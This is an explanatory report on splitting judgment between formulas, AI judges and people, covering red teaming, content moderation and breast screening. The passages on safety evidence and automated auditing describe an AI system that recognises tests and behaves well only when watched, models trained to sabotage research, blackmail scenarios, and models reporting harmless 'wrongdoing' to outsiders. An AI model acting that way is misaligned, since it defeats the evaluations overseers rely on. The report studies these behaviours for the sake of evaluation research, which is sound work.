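Dawes argued in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* that even formulas with weights chosen by intuition, or simply set equal, beat experts at predicting a numerical outcome from numerical information. In his view, people are good at knowing what to look for but bad at combining what they find. A formula treats the same case the same way every time, while a person's weights shift with tiredness, the order of the cases and whichever detail is vivid.

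A middle course is to have the judge consider the parts before making an overall judgment. In the 1950s the psychologist Daniel Kahneman redesigned the Israeli army's interviews so that interviewers rated six traits one at a time and only then gave an overall impression. Both the sum of the six ratings and the delayed impression predicted soldiers' performance much better than the old interviews had. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* reports a loosely similar result, in which a judge reading the whole checklist and giving one score did as well as the more elaborate grouping.

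This research is a serious objection to handing the final weighing to a person by default. It applies most directly when there is an outcome to predict. *Statistical Prediction versus Clinical Prediction* (Dawes, Faust and Meehl, 1993) begins with parole decisions in Pennsylvania. Researchers can later check whether a released prisoner reoffended, so they can show that one method predicts this better than another, but they can't check in the same way whether he deserved to be released. A formula might likewise be shown to predict which chatbot replies lead people to stop their medicine suddenly. A formula can also be more consistent than a nurse in judging whether a reply respected the woman's autonomy. That consistency is worth something to the people affected, but nobody can show that the formula is more accurate.

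The research also mostly concerns people who weren't trying to satisfy the formula. Dawes's rough weights work partly because good signs tend to occur together, so almost any sensible weighting puts the same cases near the top. Before training, chatbot replies that cover the minor points probably also usually get the main decision right. Training on the weighted sum can break that link, because the model can learn to cover the minor points without getting the main decision right. The same rubric might therefore be reasonable for comparing two finished models but a poor reward for training either of them.

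### The broken leg

Meehl allowed one exception. Suppose a formula correctly gives a 90% chance that a professor will go to the cinema on Friday, and then someone learns that he has just broken his leg. Anyone sensible would ignore the formula. Broken legs are too rare for the formula to include, but they obviously make a trip to the cinema unlikely.

A reply that meets every criterion in a rubric may still be dangerous because of something the user said twenty messages earlier. If reviewers can foresee the problem, as they could with signs of mania, they can add a condition to the rubric that fails the reply outright. Human judgment is more useful for facts that nobody foresaw.

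Clinicians who were free to overrule a formula have tended to do worse than the formula alone, because they made too many exceptions. Meehl's example of the broken leg is convincing because the fact is easy to check and nobody doubts what it implies. A reviewer's feeling that a reply is manipulative may be right, but it is harder to check and its implications are less clear. A developer could ask reviewers who overrule a score to name the fact that the rubric missed, and then check whether their exceptions improve the verdicts. This rule applies only to questions of accuracy, so it doesn't cover decisions that are the woman's own to make.

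### Evidence that shares an assumption

Combining the parts can also go wrong when they are pieces of evidence about a single question, such as whether a new AI system is safe to release. Bowkis and colleagues worry that such evidence may share assumptions. They give the example of ten research papers that all suggest a system is not scheming (secretly pursuing its own goal) and all rely on the same theory of how AI systems behave.

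Suppose a developer runs ten tests on a dangerous system, and each has a 20% chance of missing the danger. If the tests fail independently, the chance that all ten miss it is 0.2^10, or about one in ten million.

Now suppose there is a 5% chance that the system can recognise a test and behaves well whenever it does, so that all ten tests miss the danger together. The chance that it passes everything is then:

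0.05 + 0.95 × 0.2¹⁰ ≈ 5%

That is about half a million times higher than the first estimate. Running a hundred more tests of the same kind would leave it at 5%. Adding a single test that worked even on a system that recognised the others would lower it to about 1%, assuming the new test had the same 20% chance of missing the danger.

Bowkis and colleagues expect the problem to grow as AI agents do more of the research, since copies of one model have the same training and are likely to have the same blind spots. Comparing the papers in pairs may not be enough, because results can be dependent as a group even when every pair is independent. An agent could simplify the combination by picking out a few key papers, but the verdict would then depend on the agent's choice. Safety engineers sometimes draw a network showing which pieces of evidence depend on which assumptions, but this helps only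 with assumptions that somebody has noticed.

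## Which parts of red teaming are automated, and who decides what counts as harm?

Red teaming, the probing of an AI system for harmful or unwanted behaviour, has six steps: choosing the harms to look for, writing probes (messages or simulated situations that might bring those harms out), running them on the system, judging the responses, interpreting the overall pattern and deciding what to do about it. Researchers usually report an attack success rate, the share of attempts that an evaluator counts as having produced harm.

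Automation began with the middle steps. In 2022, Ethan Perez and colleagues had one language model write questions for another while a classifier picked out the offensive replies. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reports that the attacking model's instructions were a single sentence. The paper reviews 228 published exercises and methods, 190 of them automated.

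### Automated auditing tools

Petri, a free tool that Anthropic released in October 2025, automates most of the work between having an idea for a test and reading the results. A researcher writes a seed instruction, a short description of a situation to test, such as an AI agent that oversees a company's email and has a reason to blackmail someone. An auditor model invents the company, simulates its people and software, and adapts as the model being tested responds. A judge model then scores the transcript for traits such as deception and sycophancy, and Petri picks out the most worrying transcripts for people to read.

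The first trial used 111 seed instructions on 14 models. The January 2026 version had 181, which people had drafted, tried out and revised after reading the transcripts. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) warns that a model's absolute scores depend on how many of the scenarios could plausibly bring out the behaviour, a number it calls "largely arbitrary". A deception score is therefore weak evidence of how often a model deceives its users, although researchers can still compare two models on the same scenarios.

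Bloom, a companion tool, also automates scenario writing. A researcher describes one behaviour, and AI models devise situations that might produce it, run them, score the results and write a report on the whole set. Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues (2025) found in *Bloom* that the scenarios depend on which model writes them. When asked for questions to test political bias, GPT-5 wrote mostly neutral ones, while Grok 4 wrote more with a Democratic slant than any other model.

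These tools are now in regular use. Anthropic has run Petri on every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5, and AISI has used it to test whether models would sabotage AI research. In May 2026, Anthropic handed Petri's development to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit, so that people would see its results as neutral. Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri* documentation now covers both tools. The table shows roughly how they divide the work.

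| Step | What AI does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing harms | Little | Name the behaviour or risk |
| Writing probes | Writes scenarios and messages | Write seed instructions and check samples |
| Running probes | Nearly everything | Set the limits |
| Judging responses | Scores every transcript | Read a selection |
| Interpreting the pattern | Groups results and drafts reports | Decide which findings matter |
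| Deciding what to do | Little | Release, retrain or hold back the model |

In some Petri tests, models discovered wrongdoing at a fictional company and tried to report it to outsiders. When Anthropic's researchers made the "wrongdoing" plainly harmless, such as putting sugar in candy, some models still tried to report it. This suggests that the models were partly following a familiar story rather than acting only on conscience. The researchers could not have learned this from the judge's scores alone, because somebody had to think of trying the harmless version.

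*Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) reports that a person working with an automated auditor identified all three models that had been trained to sabotage Anthropic and flagged neither of two harmless ones. The saboteurs had not been trained to hide what they were doing, so this was a fairly easy test.

### Keeping a person at each step

In *Who Does What in AI Auditing?*, Park, Barreto and colleagues (2026) divided the steps more deliberately between humans and AI in a system for testing shopping assistants. An AI suggests probes, such as a user asking which supplements their mother could take instead of medication she can't afford. The human auditor chooses what to send and reads the replies unaided. The AI then flags possible failures and drafts a report, and the auditor confirms or rejects each flag and edits the draft. Another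 AI program groups the finished reports, and the company's staff decide which problems matter.

Seventy-one auditors tried the system with and without AI help. The help raised their average attack success rate from 4.0% to 14.2% and broadened the range of attacks they tried. The designers had left the final judgment of harm to people because they considered models unreliable at it, but the auditors often accepted the AI's flags and draft reports with little change, so in practice the model often made that judgment. The flagging program and the shopping assistant both ran on versions of Google's Gemini 2.5, so they may well have had some of the same blind spots.

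### How instructions steer the search

Instructions shape what red teamers find, even when AI does all the probing. To measure this, Feffer and colleagues took the instructions from five real exercises and had a model rewrite each set for three kinds of harm (physical harm, psychological harm and harm to autonomy) at three levels of detail, which gave 45 versions. The same AI attacker wrote 100 probes from each version and tried them on five target models, for a total of 22,500 attempts. An AI judge decided which attempts succeeded.

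Instructions with examples succeeded 21.7% of the time, compared with 14.4% for those without. Instructions that defined the harm succeeded 15.1% of the time, compared with 18.7% for those that didn't. Feffer and colleagues suggest that an example gives the attacker a pattern to imitate, while a definition may trigger refusals. Changing the kind of harm typically shifted the odds of success by a factor of 1.24, nearly as much as changing the target model, at 1.31. They conclude that coverage is "a design decision", because an exercise can't show that a model is free of harms nobody told the red team to look for.

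The findings about examples and definitions are the weakest, because the original five texts that included them also differed from the others in other ways. All the attackers were AI models, and people might respond differently to the same wording. Still, *Audit tools of the trade* (2026) also reports that what an automated auditor brings out can depend on the context it receives. The lower success rate is a poor reason to leave definitions out, because readers can't tell what the rate measures without a definition.

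### Where definitions of harm come from

In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) reviewed 76 red-teaming papers from academic venues and found that only five developed their own definition of harm. Twenty-three adopted a definition from earlier work, 18 left it to the model doing the judging, and 23 gave none. Some papers combined these approaches.

For *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026) interviewed 22 practitioners, mostly academic researchers, including fifteen PhD students. Ten reused existing collections of probes, along with the definitions of harm built into them. Some did so because little else was available or because it made their results comparable with earlier papers. One practitioner chose mostly requests for illegal advice because fake news about celebrities seemed less serious. Another,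 building a test about stigma, kept the stigmas that seemed reasonable to his team and to people living in the United States.

Decisions about what counts as harm are moral judgments, though the people making them often treated red teaming as a technical task. All 22 of them had a background in computer science, and none had worked with experts from outside computing on red teaming. They often didn't consider whom a response might harm, so a test might treat a teenager and a pharmacist as the same user. An inherited definition of harm is also hard to contest, because nobody on the current project chose it.

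### Doing what was asked and causing harm

Wan and colleagues then tested how much the definition matters by having different evaluators judge the same responses. Using one attack method, they sent 520 harmful requests to each of two small open models from Meta, Llama-2 and Llama-3, and collected 1,040 responses. The eight evaluators were a program that looks for refusal phrases, three safety classifiers, and GPT-4o with four sets of instructions. The paper's first author also labelled every response by hand.

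| Evaluator | Llama-2 success rate | Llama-3 success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels | 4.2% | 5.0% |
| Refusal phrases | 6.7% | 6.3% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 6.7% | 5.8% |
| HarmBench classifier | 4.4% | 1.9% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 3.5% | 7.7% |
| GPT-4o, four sets of instructions | 4.4–6.3% | 4.6–6.2% |

The highest and lowest rates, 7.7% and 1.9%, come from the same 520 Llama-3 responses. Llama-2 looks more vulnerable under the HarmBench classifier, while Llama-3 looks more vulnerable under OpenAI Moderation. Given the number of comparisons, the HarmBench gap could be chance, but the OpenAI gap probably isn't. The human labels show little difference between the models.

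The evaluators agreed on 928 of the 1,040 responses (89%), but nearly all of those were failed attacks. The 112 disputed responses contained 39 of the 48 that the human annotator had labelled harmful. The evaluators were more reliable when the difference between attacks was large, and all eight agreed that a second, much more effective attack beat the first by a wide margin.

Some disagreements were plain mistakes. OpenAI Moderation, which saw only the response, flagged 32 Llama-3 replies that the phrase-matching program identified as refusals, mostly of requests about bombs or weapons. Other disagreements came from where the cut-off for harm was set. When GPT-4o rated harm from 1 to 5, the success rate was 4.6% if scores of 3 and above counted as successes, and 1.3% if only 5s did.

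The hardest disagreements were about what counts as harm. When asked for fake news, Llama-3 produced an absurd story about pirates demanding a victim's underwear. Llama Guard and OpenAI Moderation flagged it for violence, while the HarmBench classifier and one version of the GPT-4o judge treated it as parody. Llama-3 arguably complied, since it wrote a false news story, but hardly anyone would believe it. Wan and colleagues separate the question of whether the model did what the user asked, which they call instruction compliance, from whether the output could do harm, which they call harmful consequence.

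A refusal can also do harm, for example by turning away someone in distress. If a red team used the antidepressant conversation as a probe, a program that looked for refusals would count the chatbot's reply as a successful attack because the chatbot helped. It would count a flat refusal to discuss medication as safe, although the patients' advocate might think the refusal made the user more likely to stop the medication abruptly.

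The human labels combine the two questions. For severe requests, such as those about weapons or hacking, the annotator counted a response as harmful if it offered steps towards the goal, even if they wouldn't work. For milder ones, such as fake news, the response had to be capable of causing harm, so obvious jokes didn't count. This standard is sensible, but it reflects one person's judgment. She also couldn't always apply it, because a false claim about an unfamiliar country can look plausible. Wan and colleagues therefore treat her labels as a reference point rather than the truth.

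### When practitioners trust an AI judge

The practitioners in the interview study mostly used AI judges because they had too much to read. One had run a competition that produced more than two million chats. Another said that human evaluators were hard to recruit. Most still considered human judgment more trustworthy, but only eight of the 22 reported using it in their evaluations.

One practitioner had seen an AI judge give different scores to the same prompt, and another complained that people adopted judges without first testing them on the task. A third pointed out that only a professional could tell whether instructions for making poison gas were accurate. Some cases puzzled the practitioners themselves. Two weren't sure whether a chatbot that supplied Ed Sheeran's lyrics had violated copyright, and a researcher working abroad struggled with prompts about cannabis because the law there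 differed from his home country's. An AI judge would give each of these cases a score, which could hide that the people running the test didn't know the answer.

One practitioner combined three automated evaluators, hoping they would make up for each other's weaknesses. Combining them helps only if they make different mistakes. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared four AI judges with human labels and found several kinds of request on which the judges were almost unanimous and usually wrong.

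### The case for automating more

Despite these problems, there are good reasons to automate much of red teaming. The number of possible conversations is effectively unlimited, and many organisations that use AI lack the staff and expertise to run a serious exercise of their own. With Petri, a researcher can test an idea with a few minutes of hands-on work. Automation also improves coverage. People tend to return to attacks they already know, and the auditors in Park and colleagues' study tried a wider range of attacks when they had AI suggestions.

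An AI judge can also be more consistent than a tired reviewer, although this depends on the model. When Gupta and colleagues had judges score the same transcripts five times, the Claude models almost never changed their scores, while GPT-5's scores varied much more. A consistent judge makes a comparison between two models fairer if its mistakes affect both equally, but OpenAI Moderation made its mistakes mainly on Llama-3.

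Automation can spare people from inventing and reading some disturbing material, a burden that content moderators know well. Feffer and colleagues automated both the attacks and the judging, but they still read accounts of murder, abuse and self-harm when they checked the results. If a tool passes on only the worst transcripts, people read less, but each transcript they read is more likely to be upsetting.

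Making more attempts also raises the chance of a false alarm, because many evaluations count an attack as successful if the judge flags even one of many responses. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless responses, the chance of at least one false alarm in 100 independent attempts that all produce harmless responses is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. *A Coin Flip for Safety* found that one method that relied on large numbers of attempts had the highest reported success rate in a comparison, but the lowest after correction for false alarms. The paper recommends collecting several flagged responses instead of stopping at the first.

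### Is a small labelled sample enough?

Wan and colleagues suggest checking an AI judge against a small sample of human labels where possible. This takes little work and would catch some serious faults. For instance, a random sample of 100 of the Llama-3 responses would include about six refusals that OpenAI Moderation had flagged as harmful, and a reviewer would probably notice them quickly.

A small random sample is much worse at showing what a judge misses. Humans labelled only 48 of the 1,040 responses as harmful, so a sample of 100 would contain about five. A judge that never reported harm would agree with the labels on about 95% of the sample. Adding more responses on which evaluators disagree would make the check more informative, but it would still miss harms that every evaluator overlooks. Gupta and colleagues compared Bloom's judges with human scores on 40 transcripts, and the best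 judge's scores had a correlation of 0.86 with the human scores. But the transcripts covered 12 behaviours, and three or four transcripts per behaviour are too few to show that the judge is reliable on any one of them.

The sample must also resemble the cases the judge will evaluate. *A Coin Flip for Safety* used 6,642 human labels to test judges that had done well in earlier checks, and found them only slightly better than chance when the attacks, target models and topics varied. This result probably exaggerates the problem in ordinary use, because people labelled only responses that another AI judge had already flagged. That excluded most of the easy refusals, which made up much of the agreement in Wan and colleagues' experiment. However, the flagged responses determine the success rate.

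Even a large and representative sample would only show whether the judge agrees with whoever labelled it. The labellers for *A Coin Flip for Safety* counted a response as harmful if the model complied, whether or not the instructions it gave would work. Wan's annotator applied that rule only to severe requests. A judge could match one set of labels closely and do badly on the other without misreading any response.

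A sample of conversations labelled by people can show whether an AI judge matches their labels, but it can't settle whose idea of harm the judge should apply. Suppose a psychiatrist and a patients' advocate separately label the same 200 conversations about antidepressants, and the judge agrees with the psychiatrist on 92% of them and with the advocate on 71%. The developer then knows that the judge is closer to the psychiatrist's standard, and has to decide whether that is the standard it wants.

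## What has automated content moderation shown?

Social media companies have for years divided judgments between machines and people on an enormous scale. In three months, YouTube removed 9 million videos and 1.16 billion comments, according to Rachel Griffin and Erik Stallman in Verfassungsblog's *A Systemic Approach to Implementing the DSA's Human-in-the-Loop Requirement* (2024). Moderating a post is much like judging a chatbot's reply, because both require deciding whether something is acceptable under a standard that somebody else wrote.

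### How a platform divides the work

Platforms usually start with the checks that need the least computing power. A matching program compares each upload with a database of known material, as YouTube's Content ID does with files that copyright holders supply. Classifiers trained on labelled examples then estimate how likely the post is to contain nudity, hate speech or a scam. Running a large language model on every post is often too slow and expensive. Kath, Badhe and colleagues (2026) explain in *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* that platforms therefore tend to save these models for ambiguous cases, such as sarcasm and complex harassment, that smaller models misclassify.

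People now mostly label training data and review edge cases and appeals, according to *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT* (Neumann, Turk and colleagues, 2026). Policy specialists write the rules and revise them as language and events change.

| Step | Who or what does it | What the answer depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Matching | A program | The file alone |
| Classifying | A small trained model | Mostly the words or the image |
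| Applying a written policy | A language model | The post, the policy and any context the platform supplies |
| Review | A moderator | Also the speaker, audience and purpose, if the moderator can see them |
| Appeal | A moderator, a program or both | The same, plus anything the user adds |
| Changing the policy | Policy staff | What the platform wants to allow |

Even an exact match shows only that the file is a copy. A news programme and a terrorist recruiter can post the same clip for different purposes. Similarly, a message such as "I'm going to kill you" may be a threat or a joke between friends, depending on who wrote it and to whom.

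### How a nudity rule lost its exception

In October 2020, an Instagram user in Brazil posted a pink picture for a breast cancer awareness campaign. It contained eight photographs of symptoms, five of them showing uncovered nipples. A classifier trained to detect nudity removed the post. Facebook (now Meta) already had a written exception for breast cancer awareness, and the picture's Portuguese title made its purpose clear, but the automated system failed to recognise the words "breast cancer".

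The user appealed, but Facebook restored the post only in December, after the Oversight Board took up the case. Facebook had set up the Board to review its content decisions. The campaign was over by then, and the Board's *Breast cancer symptoms and nudity* treats this as irreversible harm. Facebook argued that the Board should consider only the outcome, not whether a machine or a person had produced it. The Board disagreed and ruled in January 2021 that enforcement by automation alone, without adequate human oversight, interferes with freedom of expression.

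The classifier correctly detected nipples in the picture, and the standard was also adequate. But the process did not account for the post's purpose, because the step that should have detected the exception failed.

The Oversight Board asked for better detection of text in images, a right to appeal to a person in nudity cases, and regular audits of a representative sample of automated removals. Meta improved the detection. In one 30-day period in 2023, this helped send human reviewers 2,500 posts that the system would previously have removed, according to Meta's *Enabling Users to Raise Awareness for Breast Cancer*. But Meta declined to guarantee a human appeal, and it said it already did the audits but published no evidence. The Board's *Breast Self-Exam* (2024) records that in 2023 Meta removed a breast self-examination video that had been on Facebook for nine years, and again restored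 it only after the Board intervened.

A current language model could probably read the Portuguese title and apply the exception. This kind of failure should become rarer as models improve, because the image contained the information needed to avoid it.

### When the post doesn't contain the answer

Some communities have reclaimed slurs, and their members now use the words to express pride or affection. The same sentence can be friendly from a member of the group and abusive from an outsider. Slurs resemble the thick concepts that Bernard Williams described, with the added difficulty that the text may not show who is speaking.

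*Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026), a November audit, tested whether AI systems could tell the two uses apart. It used 300 posts, 100 for each of three slurs: the n-word, the f-word (a slur against gay men) and the b-word (used against women). At least five members of the relevant community had labelled each post. The audit covered four moderation systems (OpenAI's Omni-Moderation, Llama Guard 3, ShieldGemma and WildGuard), four general-purpose models (GPT-4o, Llama 3, Gemma 2 and WildChat) and Perspective API, an older tool that Google is retiring.

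No system agreed reliably with the community labels. Chance and Chang measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected from random labeling. Across all three slurs, scores ranged from −0.10 to 0.30 and were highest for the b-word. The systems did worst on language reclaimed by Black communities: nearly every score for the n-word was negative, and the best was 0.04. About 59% of the posts were reclaimed uses, and only two systems, both given extra instructions, were more accurate than labeling every post "reclaimed" would have been.

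WildGuard flagged every reclaimed post as harmful. Its developers built it to screen requests to chatbots, so the test is weak evidence of how well it does that job. But Chance and Chang point out that platforms increasingly reuse such tools. Systems built for moderation did no better overall than general-purpose models.

The researchers then gave the systems definitions of reclaimed and derogatory use. This helped GPT-4o, Omni-Moderation, Gemma 2 and ShieldGemma but made Llama 3 and WildChat worse. ShieldGemma's F1 score for recognising reclaimed use rose from 0.45 to 0.64, mainly because it became more lenient. Its estimated probability of a violation fell by 0.13 on average for reclaimed posts, but also by 0.06 for derogatory ones, which increases the risk of missing real abuse. The models that wrote explanations began repeating the wording of the definitions, whatever their verdict. Applying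 the definition of reclaimed use also requires knowing whether the speaker belongs to the community, which the definition can't supply.

### How far to trust the community labels

The labels themselves are unreliable. Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026), in *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, collected them from 21 people recruited through groups for Black, queer and female AI researchers. Agreement on Krippendorff's alpha, a similar measure for several raters, was 0.21 for the b-word, 0.15 for the f-word and 0.06 for the n-word. In interviews, annotators attributed their different readings partly to their upbringing and experience.

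The systems also did best on the b-word and worst on the n-word. If five or six people barely agree, their majority vote is partly chance, and even an excellent judge would struggle to match it. Some of the gap between communities may come from unreliable labels. But that doesn't excuse a system that flags everything, and Llama Guard 3 flagged f-word and n-word posts at high rates even when the use was reclaimed.

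The comparison also put the models at a slight disadvantage. The annotators were asked to assume that the author belonged to the community, but the models' basic instructions didn't mention this. The longer instructions for most of the models did, so some of the improvement may have come from this assumption rather than from the definitions. All the models date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may make better use of the clues in a post.

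Chance and Chang recommend automating only the categories in which meaning doesn't depend on the speaker's identity, sending the rest to human reviewers, and involving communities in writing the policy. Human review may not make verdicts more consistent, because reviewers from the same community would often disagree. The better argument for involving the community is that its members have a claim to help decide how others treat their words. A platform would still have to decide which members to ask when they disagree.

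### Giving the rules to a chatbot

In a July 2026 paper, Neumann and colleagues argue against the now common idea that a platform can govern its moderation by giving a language model the written policy as a prompt. The paper reports no experiment. They point out that the model's developer also gives it instructions, which usually take priority over the platform's, so a rule the platform considers firm is only one of several instructions the model receives. They add that prompts can fail in ordinary use and that users can try to manipulate the model through what they post.

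The larger concern for Neumann and colleagues is the work moderators do besides applying rules. Moderators discuss hard cases, hear appeals and notice when a word has changed its meaning. In communities run by volunteers, this is also how moderators learn. If a model takes over, they may lose that knowledge and start rewording their rules to suit the model instead of their members. Neumann and colleagues conclude that language models should only assist or supplement human decisions, because a model can't take responsibility for them.

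The audit supports part of this argument, since definitions in the prompt changed the explanations more than the decisions. But a written prompt, like a published rubric, is easier to contest and correct. Chance and Chang found no way to steer Llama Guard 3 or WildGuard, whose criteria were harder to inspect. For Llama Guard, this may partly reflect how they set up the test, since Kath and colleagues describe the model as accepting a custom policy. The conclusion that models should only assist also goes further than the argument justifies, because a company can be accountable for a spam filter without anyone approving each deletion.

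A platform that leaves hard cases to people has to find those cases first. In *Humans and AI Respond Similarly to Task Difficulty*, Davidson (2026) tested the length of a model's written reasoning as one possible signal of difficulty. He showed 1,854 people pairs of artificial posts and asked which was more likely to violate a hate speech policy, then gave six models the same pairs. When both posts contained the same slur, people took 31% longer and the models wrote between 51% and 306% more reasoning.

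Human time and the amount of model reasoning were closely correlated when averaged over combinations of slurs (0.85 to 0.93), but only weakly correlated for individual decisions (0.15 to 0.19). The amount of reasoning might therefore help a platform choose which kinds of post to send to people, but it is a much weaker guide for choosing individual posts. Like routing by confidence, this approach could also miss a model's confident mistakes.

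### Meta's change in 2026

Meta (2026) announced in March that it would use more advanced AI for moderation over the next few years and rely less on outside contractors. It would introduce each system only after it consistently outperformed existing methods. Meta reported that in early tests, the systems caught twice as much adult sexual solicitation as review teams, with over 60% fewer mistakes. They covered languages spoken by 98% of people online, whereas the previous systems covered about 80 languages. One stopped an account takeover by combining a login from a new place, a changed password and profile edits, each of which would have looked harmless to a reviewer.

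People would still design and evaluate the systems and make the most serious decisions, such as those on reports to the police and appeals against disabled accounts.

Press reports suggest a faster change. Hutchinson's *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI* (2026) cites a June Financial Times report that AI was doing half of Meta's review work and that the company wanted to reach 90% by the end of the year. The headline overstates this, because the 90% refers to review work, not staff. The News International's *Why Meta plans to replace 90% of content moderation with AI* (2026) adds that the target applied to specific content formats. APC's *Meta’s AI ambitions and platform integrity in South Asia* notes that Meta had also announced 8,000 job cuts in May, including some in the teams that deal with abuse of its platforms.

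In November, Meta employees told the Guardian that the company's AI moderation systems missed nuance, particularly in languages other than English, and removed posts that should have stayed up. They also said that some teams had half to two-thirds of their former staff and that users had more trouble getting mistakes corrected. Meta replied that in its latest tests the new systems made 13% fewer mistakes than people "on average" and found 10% more violations. Harrison Dupré (2026) reports both accounts in *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*.

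Neither account is strong evidence. The employees see only the failures that reach them, which may be a small and unrepresentative share, and some have watched colleagues lose their jobs. Meta chose its own tests, and its statement didn't break the results down by language or kind of content.

### What an average can hide

The two accounts could also both be true. Suppose people and AI each judge the same million posts, 900,000 in English and 100,000 in other languages, and people make mistakes on 5% of the posts in each group. These figures are invented, apart from the 13% reduction.

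| Posts | Number | Mistakes by people | Mistakes by AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 900,000 | 45,000 | 33,500 |
| Other languages | 100,000 | 5,000 | 10,000 |
| **All** | **1,000,000** | **50,000** | **43,500** |

The AI makes 13% fewer mistakes overall but twice as many in languages other than English. An employee who handles complaints in Portuguese would see the system get much worse.

Averages also usually count every mistake equally, although wrongly removing a joke is less serious than leaving up a call to attack a neighbourhood. And they don't show whether mistakes fall repeatedly on the same people. A thousand moderators will misjudge different posts, so a user who loses one post may keep the next, whereas a single model that consistently misjudges one kind of post might remove every post in a health campaign on the same day.

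Finally, someone had to decide what counted as a mistake. If Meta's testers compared each verdict with the company's policy, removing a reclaimed slur that the policy wrongly prohibits would count as correct. Chance and Chang found that failures like those in their audit can't be seen in overall accuracy, only in results split by community.

The Oversight Board wants more of this information to be public. In *Meta’s Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale*, by Aswad, Carozza and colleagues, its co-chairs responded to the March announcement by asking for regular audits of actual performance, independent oversight, and published tests of how the models perform across cultures and conflict zones. They also warned that AI systems still struggle with sarcasm, humour and coded language.

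On 1 October the Oversight Board followed this with *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation* (2026). The page announces research that will lead to guidance, but it contains no finished principles, even though its subtitle includes the phrase "key principles for the tech industry". The Board invites public comments on when to send posts to human reviewers, how appeals should work and how to audit the models. It has had early, confidential access to Meta's new system, which should help it give informed advice but doesn't let outsiders check the company's figures.

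### What European law reserves for staff

Article 20 of the EU's Digital Services Act, adopted in 2022, gives users a right to complain to a platform about its moderation decisions. Under Article 20(6), the platform must decide these complaints "under the supervision of appropriately qualified staff" and not by automated means alone. This requirement applies only to complaints, so a platform can still fully automate the original decision.

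Griffin and Stallman argue that staff don't have to reread every complaint, because Recital 58, an introductory passage in the law, requires human review of complaint systems rather than of individual complaints. They would prefer a smaller, better-paid group of experts to examine representative samples and correct the system, because overloaded moderators tend to rubber-stamp its decisions. But they think people who lose their accounts should generally be able to talk to a person.

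Their proposal would probably improve accuracy more than a hurried look at each complaint. But Article 20(6) refers to "decisions", which leaves room for a stricter reading. A sample also doesn't help users whose wrongly removed posts aren't in it. An audit the following spring would have been too late for the Brazilian user, who needed someone to look at the picture in October.

By their own figures, platforms often reverse moderation decisions when users complain. They have reversed 30% of the 165 million decisions that users appealed internally since the Digital Services Act took effect, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026). Maynard, in *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers*, calculates a rate of 39.1% for the second half of 2025, or 17.7 million reversals among the 45.3 million complaints with a reported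 outcome. TikTok reversed 46.2% and YouTube 9.6%.

Reversal rates measure how often appeals succeed, not how often platforms remove posts by mistake. If a platform removes 1,000 posts, 50 users appeal and 20 win, the reversal rate is 40%, but the platform has admitted mistakes in only 2% of its removals, and nobody has rechecked the other 950. A low reversal rate can mean careful first decisions or a reluctance to admit mistakes. The totals also don't separate decisions made by machines from those made by people, so they can't show which needed correcting more often.

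Users can take a dispute to an independent body, but very few do. In the second half of 2025, these bodies decided 7,770 disputes, 85.5% of them against the platform. Default decisions, in which the user wins because the platform never sent the disputed content, inflate that percentage. Appeals Centre Europe, one of these bodies, describes a large number of them in its *Transparency Report* (2026).

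The Commission also reports that 99% of moderation decisions in the first half of 2025 enforced platforms' own terms rather than the law. An appeal can correct how a platform applies its standard, but the platform still chooses that standard in most cases.

### Harm to moderators

Human review can be hard on the reviewers. Griffin and Stallman describe the work as fast, stressful, poorly paid and closely monitored, with much of it outsourced to poorer countries. They think some psychological strain is unavoidable when people look at harmful material all day. They also doubt that it serves anyone's dignity to have a badly treated worker on the other side of the world glance at a disputed post.

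Automation can spare human reviewers from graphic content, which is a reason to use it even where the machine is slightly less accurate. Meta lists repetitive review of such content among the tasks better suited to technology, and the Oversight Board also counts sparing reviewers the worst material as a benefit. Better pay and shorter shifts would help reviewers too, but they wouldn't make the images less disturbing.

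As in red teaming, automation reduces people's exposure to distressing material but doesn't end it, because people still label examples and check results. It helps most with material that a program can recognise without knowing who posted it or why, such as another copy of a known child abuse image. Reclaimed slurs and health campaigns need more human attention but are usually less distressing to review. Sparing moderators conflicts most with the need for human judgment when a post is both distressing and ambiguous, such as a video of a killing that might be propaganda or the only evidence of a crime.

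## What has clinical decision support shown?

Clinical decision support is software that helps health workers make decisions about patients, for example by scoring a scan or warning about a drug interaction. Some of these decisions are easier to check than a moderator's, because a biopsy can later show whether a radiologist was right. No test can settle the decisions that depend on what the patient values.

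### One reader or two

European breast screening programmes normally have two radiologists read every mammogram, and many countries are short of radiologists. The MASAI trial in south-west Sweden tested whether AI could select the scans that needed a second reader. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported reading or to standard double reading.

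In *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025), an AI system gave each scan a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the scans that scored 9 or below, and two read those that scored 10, about 7% of the total. The AI also marked suspicious areas on scans scoring 8 or more, but radiologists were supposed to read the scan before turning the marks on. They were also told to recall a woman for more tests if her scan scored above 9.8, unless the AI was obviously wrong.

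| | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Women recalled who had no cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Cancers found between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers that screening caught | 80.5% | 73.8% |

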